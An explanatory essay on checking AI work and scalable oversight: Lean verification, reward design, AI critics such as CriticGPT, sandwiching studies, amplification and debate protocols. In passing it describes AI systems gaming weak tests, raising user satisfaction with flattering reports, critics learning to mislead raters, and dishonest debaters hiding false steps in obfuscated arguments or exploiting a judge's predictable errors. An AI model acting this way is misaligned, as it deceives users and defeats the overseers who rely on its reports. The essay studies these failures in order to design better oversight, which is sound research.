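Experts can also be slow. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

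### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. It defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that the result is never negative, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. It will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, but anyone who meant ordinary subtraction would have proved the wrong thing. Somebody has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

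A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

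The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A correct Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to check the paper's methods before reusing them.

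Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this doesn't prevent a careful expert from confirming that a particular translation is faithful.

People also have to decide whether a result is worth having. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that formalisation doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed them itself. A system rewarded only for proofs that pass Lean could keep producing true theorems that nobody cares about.

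### When checks fail or come too late

Most checks are much weaker than Lean. A program meant to find the median of a list might sort it and return the middle item, or the later of the two middle items if the list has an even length. This gives the correct answer for every list of odd length, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. If all the tests use odd lengths, training rewards this program as much as a correct one. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which rewarded passing the two simplest tests, had a similar weakness.

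A check that works well on easy tasks can become unreliable on hard ones. Suppose tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If a model writes correct programs 10% of the time, 69% of the programs that pass are correct. On harder tasks, where it succeeds 1% of the time, only 17% are. Most of the reward then goes to wrong programs, even though the tests are no worse. Training can make this worse if the model learns what the tests miss.

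Some results arrive too slowly to train on. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't be completed overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Trials also need many patients. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. That trial produces one result about one drug, whereas a language model can have thousands of its maths answers checked in an afternoon.

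Waiting for results can also be too dangerous. An expert who rejects a poisonous treatment is prejudging it, but testing it would mean giving it to someone. Prejudgement may limit a system, but it also prevents harm that a grounded reward would reflect only afterwards.

Other goals have no result to check. For example, nobody can measure whether an obituary is fair to its subject. Developers can substitute something measurable, such as how many readers liked the obituary, but then the system learns to produce whatever readers like.

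### Choosing and auditing the reward

People still have a role in training when a system learns from results instead of human judges. They choose what to measure and have to notice when the measurement stops tracking what they want. A system rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart without making anyone fitter. The heart monitor's readings would be accurate, so someone would have to look at how the system was lowering the heart rate to see the problem.

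Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward. A neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would learn mostly from those measurements, and the user's occasional reports of satisfaction would change how much each one counted. If the reward favoured steps and the user's knees began to hurt, her complaints would reduce the weight on steps. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming the system, and accept that their approach doesn't guarantee success.

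A reply titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make powerful systems of this kind follow human commands or care about human welfare. Their proposal gives users an easier job than RLHF raters have, since a user can tell that her knees hurt without knowing anything about exercise. But the system's overall goal is now her satisfaction, which it could increase with flattering progress reports as well as with better advice. If an exercise plan causes damage that she won't feel for ten years, her feedback will be favourable until then.

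## Can AI assistance let people judge work that is beyond them?

When a task has no automatic check and its results arrive too late to train on, developers still have to rely on people's judgement. An AI model might help those people by listing possible mistakes to look into, taking over the easier parts of the judging, or answering the smaller questions that a hard question breaks into. In each case, they have to decide how far to trust help they can't fully check.

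### Models that point out flaws

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People looking for flaws saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. They found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, in roughly the same time. They also rated model-written summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

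Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, since a person who is unsure may accept any plausible complaint. To test this, the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some of the summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so help increased the number of criticisms without making them noticeably worse.

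An AI critic can help people only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models got larger, which suggests that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't convey to the person. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent evidence of a similar weakness from Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

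Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic to write the kind they preferred. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell a critique that had found it from one that only sounded expert. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

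CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes ChatGPT made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

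CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported imaginary and trivial bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer of these false alarms, though still more than people working without it. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

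False alarms become a bigger problem as the system improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If 30% of all programs are faulty, 63% of the flagged ones are faulty. If only 3% of all programs are faulty, that falls to 11%, and a reviewer who has learned from experience to dismiss the critic's flags will usually be right.

McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to train a coding system on the improved labels, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They acknowledge that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others, and that consistent new biases could make training worse. The programs in their study were also short, whereas real bugs can be spread across many files. Because the critic learns from human approval, it could learn to mislead people, so some researchers train critics against an opponent instead.

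### Testing help on people who know less than the model

To find out whether assisted people judge well, researchers need tasks that are too hard for those people but not for everyone. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach she called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better than non-experts at a task but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from experts. Researchers use the experts' answers only to score the result. If a method works reliably in such tests, people might later be able to use it on tasks where there are no better experts to ask.

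Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot, which participants could question however they liked. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it all.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
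|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants worked out their own ways of questioning the model. Some asked about each exam option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself. Others asked for definitions and facts before revealing the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them early. On the story task, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

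Assisted people did about ten percentage points better than the model alone, but the experiment was easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also left out the exam participant who had beaten the model without help and a similarly strong reader in the story group. Pooled answers with the highest possible confidence were still wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% of the time on story questions.

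Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right if they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that many participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy can produce impressive scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the others, for a score of 55%. A model scores 60% both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she answers the ones she knows and copies the model on the others, she scores 76% without checking anything it says. But once a later model knows everything she knows, the two together score no more than the model alone. The gain depends on her knowing things the model doesn't, which becomes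 less likely as models improve.

### Why people follow a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants knew anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

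In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to a language model and then answered again. Consulting the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its original answers would have raised it further. Half of the participants first read arguments from a model for both options. They scored 73% and the others 69%, too small a difference to count as an overall improvement. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

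Some people did catch the model's mistakes. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the participant answered correctly afterwards. In 20, the model simply changed its answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that searching for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

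The second study gave people much more time and outside evidence. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of follow-up questions from GPT-4 that they could look into to check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the follow-up questions likely to help a non-expert.

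Searching online often made participants' judgements worse, as they became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted any evidence for part of its explanation as support for its conclusion, a form of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). The problem persisted in a later group who were offered $15 for each correct answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing GPT-4's answer may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards its score of 75%.

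The baseline in these studies was harder to beat than in many earlier tests. Researchers often compare a method with an AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always agrees with it scores 50%. In Recchia and colleagues' studies, a person who always agreed with the advisers would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than those who consulted a modern frontier model arguing for its own preferred answer. They tested only simple methods on two-option questions, so more elaborate help could still do better.

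### Building up from easier judgements

A critique helps with one judgement. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this kind of help through recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on a job they can judge unaided. That model helps them judge a harder job while they train a second model on it, and the second model then helps them judge an even harder one.

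One proposed example is training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading and rating every draft would take a person far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can train assistants to do them. The person then rates the novel from the assistants' reports.

The method works only if the reports cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, the novels could end in any way that improves the other reports. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to assess and another point out what the list omits, though the person still has to recognise which suggestions are good.

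Assistants could also help people judge claims that they couldn't check by looking at one solution. Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it. The claim that a lock resists every method of picking it is harder to check, because nobody can try them all. In logical terms, the first claim is that some x works, and the second is that some x works for every y. A model trained to find weaknesses could propose the most promising way to pick the lock, and the person would then have to check only that one. But if the model misses the real weakness, the person will miss it too.

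McAleese and colleagues describe critiques like CriticGPT's as only the first step of this process. They didn't know when another step would be worthwhile, or whether critiques would work for that step.

### Amplification

Amplification increases a person's ability to answer or judge by letting AI assistants handle parts of the question, then trains a model on the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version that works like this:

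1. A person receives a question that is too hard for her and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person can then ask others, each answered by a separate copy.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the model to give that final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
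5. The process starts again with the improved model.

At first, the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game. Amplification has no outside measure of success, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines answers.

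The result therefore depends on the person's values as well as her knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model can estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, but someone has to decide how much reliability is worth and how much risk is acceptable. The researchers hope the model will learn these preferences along with the facts.

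If the person asks k smaller questions each time, and the process runs for n rounds after she has answered the easiest questions alone, the final model stands in for a team of this size:

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

With five questions at each level, four rounds correspond to 781 people and ten rounds to more than 12 million. Christiano calls the ideal that this process approaches HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can ask questions of assistants, each of whom is a copy of the same person with assistants of her own, and so on without end.

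Even if training can produce a model that behaves like HCH, its answers might not be good. Members of an ordinary crowd share some gaps in their knowledge, but everyone in HCH is the same person and so shares all of them. If she doesn't know that a statistical method is unreliable, neither do any of her copies. Using several people to split and combine questions would make the team more varied, though they could still share misconceptions.

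### One question, split twice

Suppose a trial reports heart attacks in 60 of 1,000 patients who took a placebo and 40 of 1,000 who took a new drug, and concludes that the drug prevents them. A person who can't evaluate the whole paper wants to know whether the trial supports this claim. She asks copies of the model three questions:

- Could the difference be luck? A copy calculates that a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if the drug did nothing.
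- Did the researchers assign patients to the groups at random? A copy finds that a computer did so.
- Could patients who dropped out have changed the result? This is too hard to answer at a glance and needs splitting again.

The second split asks about the missing patients in more detail:

- How many dropped out? The paper lists 50 from the drug group and 20 from the placebo group.
- Why did they leave? Thirty of the 50 had chest pain, while the 20 had moved away.
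- What if those 30 had heart attacks that nobody recorded? The drug group would then have had 70 heart attacks, more than the placebo group's 60.

Together, these answers mean "yes, the missing patients could have reversed the result". The first person can then conclude that the trial doesn't establish its claim, even though she never looked at the figures for missing patients.

In training, the two splits would happen in different rounds. A person would first split questions about missing patients, and the model would learn to answer them directly. In a later round, someone judging a whole trial could ask about missing patients and get a useful answer in one step. Eventually, the model would read the paper and give a verdict without asking any questions.

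### Does splitting work in practice?

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial problems, using a simple program in place of the person. In one problem, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the model has to find where an item ends up after repeated shuffles. To find where it is after 20 shuffles, the program requests its position after ten, then requests where an item starting from that position would be after ten more. Each split halves the number of shuffles, so even 63 shuffles take only a few levels of splitting.

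The models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. The number of demonstrations stayed low because a second model learned to imitate the splitting. If splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it, a small amount of human effort could support a lot of training.

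The experiments show that the loop can be stable and efficient when somebody already knows how to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people could split real questions in the same way.

Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied whether people can solve a problem together when each sees only a small part of it, an approach it called factored cognition. In an experiment it published in 2020, each participant saw a single step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Together, the participants caught some arguments for false claims. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though no argument had more than five steps.

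Summarising books is a more realistic task that splits easily into parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels, then to summarise those summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. People could judge each stage quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

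Splitting a novel may lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. If a character pockets a key in chapter 2 and uses it in chapter 30, the model that summarises chapter 2 may leave the key out because nothing in that chapter shows that it matters. A person reading the higher-level summaries wouldn't know that anything was missing.

### When the parts miss something

Some insights come from connecting facts that look unimportant separately. If the new heart drug noticeably slows the pulse, doctors could guess which patients were taking it. If those doctors also decided which chest pains counted as heart attacks, their expectations could have influenced the result. When one copy of the model lists side effects and another describes how doctors made diagnoses, neither account would look suspicious until someone put the two together.

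An experienced reviewer would avoid this by asking whether anything could have revealed who was taking the drug. Medicine has checklists because earlier reviewers missed such problems, but no checklist yet covers new kinds of problem. Amplification may therefore be better at applying what people know about judging work than at finding what they have overlooked.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question doesn't have to capture everything or be efficient. If it makes the answer even slightly better than the model's own, the model can learn from it and the next round can improve on that. A final copy could also look at the whole question along with the answers to its parts, so it could still notice connections between them. They add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies can work one after another and don't have workplace rivalries.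 This makes steady improvement plausible, but it could still stop well short of an expert's ability.

### When small errors add up

A long chain of reasoning can fail even if every step is very reliable. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain that needs 100 steps will have all of them right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The table shows how quickly this gets worse, assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them.

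| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the shuffling task. While the model was still learning, answers that depended on more levels of splitting were slightly less accurate, because each one needed several correct answers from the level below.

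Checking steps more than once can help a great deal. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority decides, a step that was right 99% of the time is right about 99.97% of the time, and the chance that all 100 steps are right rises from 37% to 97%. But copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, as GPT-4o did when reading faces, and voting adds little when that happens. Checking an answer by a second method is more promising, for example by calculating the number of missing patients both from the list of those who left and from the totals at the end of the trial.

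Leike and colleagues treat it as an open question whether mistakes grow or shrink as each model helps train the next. They suggest using groups of models and training some to look for errors. Deliberate mistakes would be harder to catch, because a system could hide one false step among many plausible ones. Debate researchers call this problem an obfuscated argument.

### What does the model learn to imitate?

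Amplification trains the model on the assisted person's final answers without requiring it to reach them the same way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because splitting a problem into pieces can be much slower than considering it as a whole. But the model could also learn a shortcut. If the people judging drug trials usually approve large trials from well-known journals, the model might learn to approve such trials without checking whether patients are missing from the results.

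The shortcut would rarely show up in tests on ordinary trials. It would cause trouble in the next round, when people relied on the model to tell them about missing patients instead of checking for themselves, as they had in the first round. The model's mistakes would then become part of the answers that the next model learned from.

Developers can reduce this risk by continuing to have people split new questions into parts and comparing the results with the model's direct answers, particularly on unusual cases. For important decisions, they could also skip the imitation and run the full process each time. Recursive reward modelling is another way to avoid the problem, since the assisted person rates what the new model produces instead of supplying answers for it to copy. However, training then rewards the new model for exploiting any errors the person makes, as in ordinary RLHF.

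### Work since 2025

Researchers still work on helping people judge AI systems, but they seem to have largely turned from amplification and recursive reward modelling to other methods. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a forum page of posts on the subject, still lists amplification among the main approaches. It says that in the field's usual set-ups, AI systems debate each other or groups of weaker systems supervise a stronger one. Of its nearly 40 posts from 2025 and 2026, several have "debate" in the title, and none has "amplification" or "recursive reward modelling". Titles are only a rough guide, since related ideas can continue under other names.

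Splitting work among copies of a model has meanwhile become useful in its own right. For example, the nine copies of Claude divided up the search for weak-to-strong methods, but no person combined their answers at every step. If oversight worked the same way, it would become a chain of AI overseers, and people would judge only some of the work.

Recchia and colleagues recommend harder tests for methods that involve a human judge. They want to know whether more time or computing power helps judges who start out believing the wrong answer, and whether a method still works as the problems get harder. They also suggest letting judges see the model's answer before the method is applied, because people overseeing a powerful system will often know or be able to guess its answer.

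## In theory, can people judge a debate between systems more capable than they are?

Amplification can fail when nobody asks the question that would expose a flaw. In debate, a second AI system is rewarded for finding such flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.

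### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when neither system expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

Each system picks the point it expects to matter most, so the judge follows only one of the possible lines of argument and never hears about the beaches or the prices. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching Go. A novice can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, even without being able to tell whether a professional's opening move was good.

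Each system chooses its own answer, so both can give the same one if they assess it as correct. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether this holds in a particular setting.

Counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. Suppose Alice, the first system, says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers 15 and 11. The upper half contains only 10, so her opponent, Bob, challenges that half. Alice then has to divide her 11 primes between 51–75 and 76–100, and Bob again challenges the half with the wrong count. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, such as "99 is prime", which the judge can easily check. A range of a billion numbers needs only 30 splits.

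### How hard a question could a debate settle?

Irving and colleagues answered this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can handle problems that are quick to solve. A judge who checks one system's answers can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as sudoku. A judge of debates can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Finding the best move in Go is in this class if the game has a limited number of moves.

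The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game of alternating moves. If the answer is yes, Alice can make a first statement and then respond to whatever Bob replies so that a simple check at the end comes out in her favour. If the answer is no, Bob always has a reply that defeats her.

This result assumes that both systems play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems. A human judge would have to rule correctly on small claims even when the correct ruling conflicts with her beliefs. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and a debate may depend on a premise that both systems accept but the judge doesn't. She would also have to rule against a system that lost the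 disputed point, even if it had said something more moving earlier.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half Alice has miscounted. A perfect player can do this for any range, but a real system can't do it for very large ones.

A dishonest system can break a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits the researcher Beth Barnes with identifying this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, and notes that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments.

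Suppose one system, Alice, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he guesses a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones. He would have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row to reach the factor, so he almost always loses to an argument that both systems know is wrong.

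### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can stop her at any step, and the judge rules on that step alone. Alice can no longer rely on ten claims about enormous ranges, because she has to show her check of every candidate. The paper proves that the system arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward, even with limited computing time.

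The protocol can also use human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Alice estimates how likely people are to answer yes to a question, and if Bob disputes her estimate, the judge collects many answers and compares their average with her estimate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out rules under which a single dispute takes more than 19 million answers, even in the easiest case the theorem covers. Mathematicians rarely try to keep such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the proof also assumes that the answers are independent and that their average is the right standard, and the second assumption fails if most people share a misconception.

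Writing everything out also makes debate much less appealing. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, including the pieces Bob would never have questioned.

### Making Alice find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the splitting, but in their version Bob only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to his error.

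In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false but that he doesn't know which, so each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is, and she doesn't. She also earns a reward at the start if Bob's estimate supports her main claim, but he already knows from the Miller-Rabin test that the number isn't prime.

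If Alice is honest and Bob gives a true claim a low probability, she can choose that claim and keep splitting it until Bob contradicts himself or the judge confirms that she is right. The potential rewards grow at each level, so catching him late more than makes up for earlier losses.

However, Bob can exploit arguments that need every part to be true. If Alice makes ten true claims, he can pretend that one of them is false without saying which. His estimate for each claim is then only 10 percentage points out, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Formally, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. For ten claims that all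 have to be true, ρ is 10.

Alice needs only one stable argument, but if she can't find one, she may lose even though her answer is true. The protocol still shouldn't reward false answers, because Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

Bob's guarantee holds on average across questions, so he may still lose on some of them. He needs only modestly more computing power than Alice if she makes few claims at a time, but the bound on how much he needs rises steeply with the number of claims. It is about 84 million times higher with ten claims per split than with two. The judge's rulings at the bottom of the debate also still have to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

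### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler way to use stability. Suppose Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the papers on the subject are sound and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If her claim is false, no more than half of the papers really support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). The misreported papers are all among the two thirds that she cited. If Bob picks one of those at random, the chance that he has caught a lie is at least:

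(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Bob picks one of the papers Alice cites, and the debate moves on to whether that paper is sound and supports the claim. He can do this without reading the papers or knowing which ones she has misreported.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. One misreported paper would overturn the claim, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. The rules limit how fragile an argument can be, and if Bob shows that hers is more fragile than that, she loses immediately.

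Sensitivity measures fragility. For a majority vote, it is the number of papers Alice cites divided by the smallest number she must have misreported if her claim is false. The table shows how sensitivity changes for 99 papers.

| Papers Alice cites | Fewest misreported if her claim is false | Chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
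| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

For other ways of combining evidence, Bob gives each part of the argument a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all parts that meets this condition. If Bob uses these weights and picks parts in proportion to them, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity whenever the errors overturn the conclusion.

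Debate saves even more rulings when the parts need splitting too. Suppose there are three levels, with 99 parts in each split and a sensitivity of at most 4. One debate then has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one small ruling, raise that chance to at least 95%. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 rulings.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask them. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of the three levels, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human rulings. This holds even if Bob is honest and everyone can see the whole argument. In general, the minimum number of rulings grows in proportion to the sensitivity raised to the power of the number of levels.

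Unlike the 2025 protocol's guarantee for Bob, this one applies to every individual question, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever its opponent does. But it covers only the same kinds of argument. A low limit blocks Alice's trick with the ten ranges but also excludes mathematical proofs in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

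Sometimes an honest system can find more robust evidence for the same claim. The Miller-Rabin test has many versions, and a number that isn't prime fails at least three quarters of them. An honest Alice could say that her number passes all of them, and Bob could check a few at random.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

The sensitivity protocol requires people to agree beforehand on how the evidence bears on the conclusion, and to correctly judge the small claims at the end. The first isn't always easy. If journals in some field reject unfavourable results, most sound papers could support a false claim without Alice misreporting anything.

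If the judge wrongly rejects even 1% of true small claims, a single loss no longer proves that Alice lied, because an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, a dishonest Alice might lose about 2.5% of debates and an honest one 1%. Telling them apart would take several hundred debates, and someone would have to know the judge's error rate.

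More debates don't help if the judge's mistakes are predictable, because Alice can misreport only the papers on which the judge will wrongly believe her. Bob's random checks will then never expose her.

### How much does the judge have to read?

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated this in bits (yes-or-no symbols). Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then that step's result and the two inputs it depends on. This takes about 23 bits for a computation with a million steps (20 to identify the step and three to check it), and about 33 for one with a billion.

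The debaters can compress the judge's own reasoning in the same way. Alice writes out what the judge would conclude at each stage, and Bob points to a mistake. The paper proves that for any problem a debate can settle efficiently, the judge only has to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

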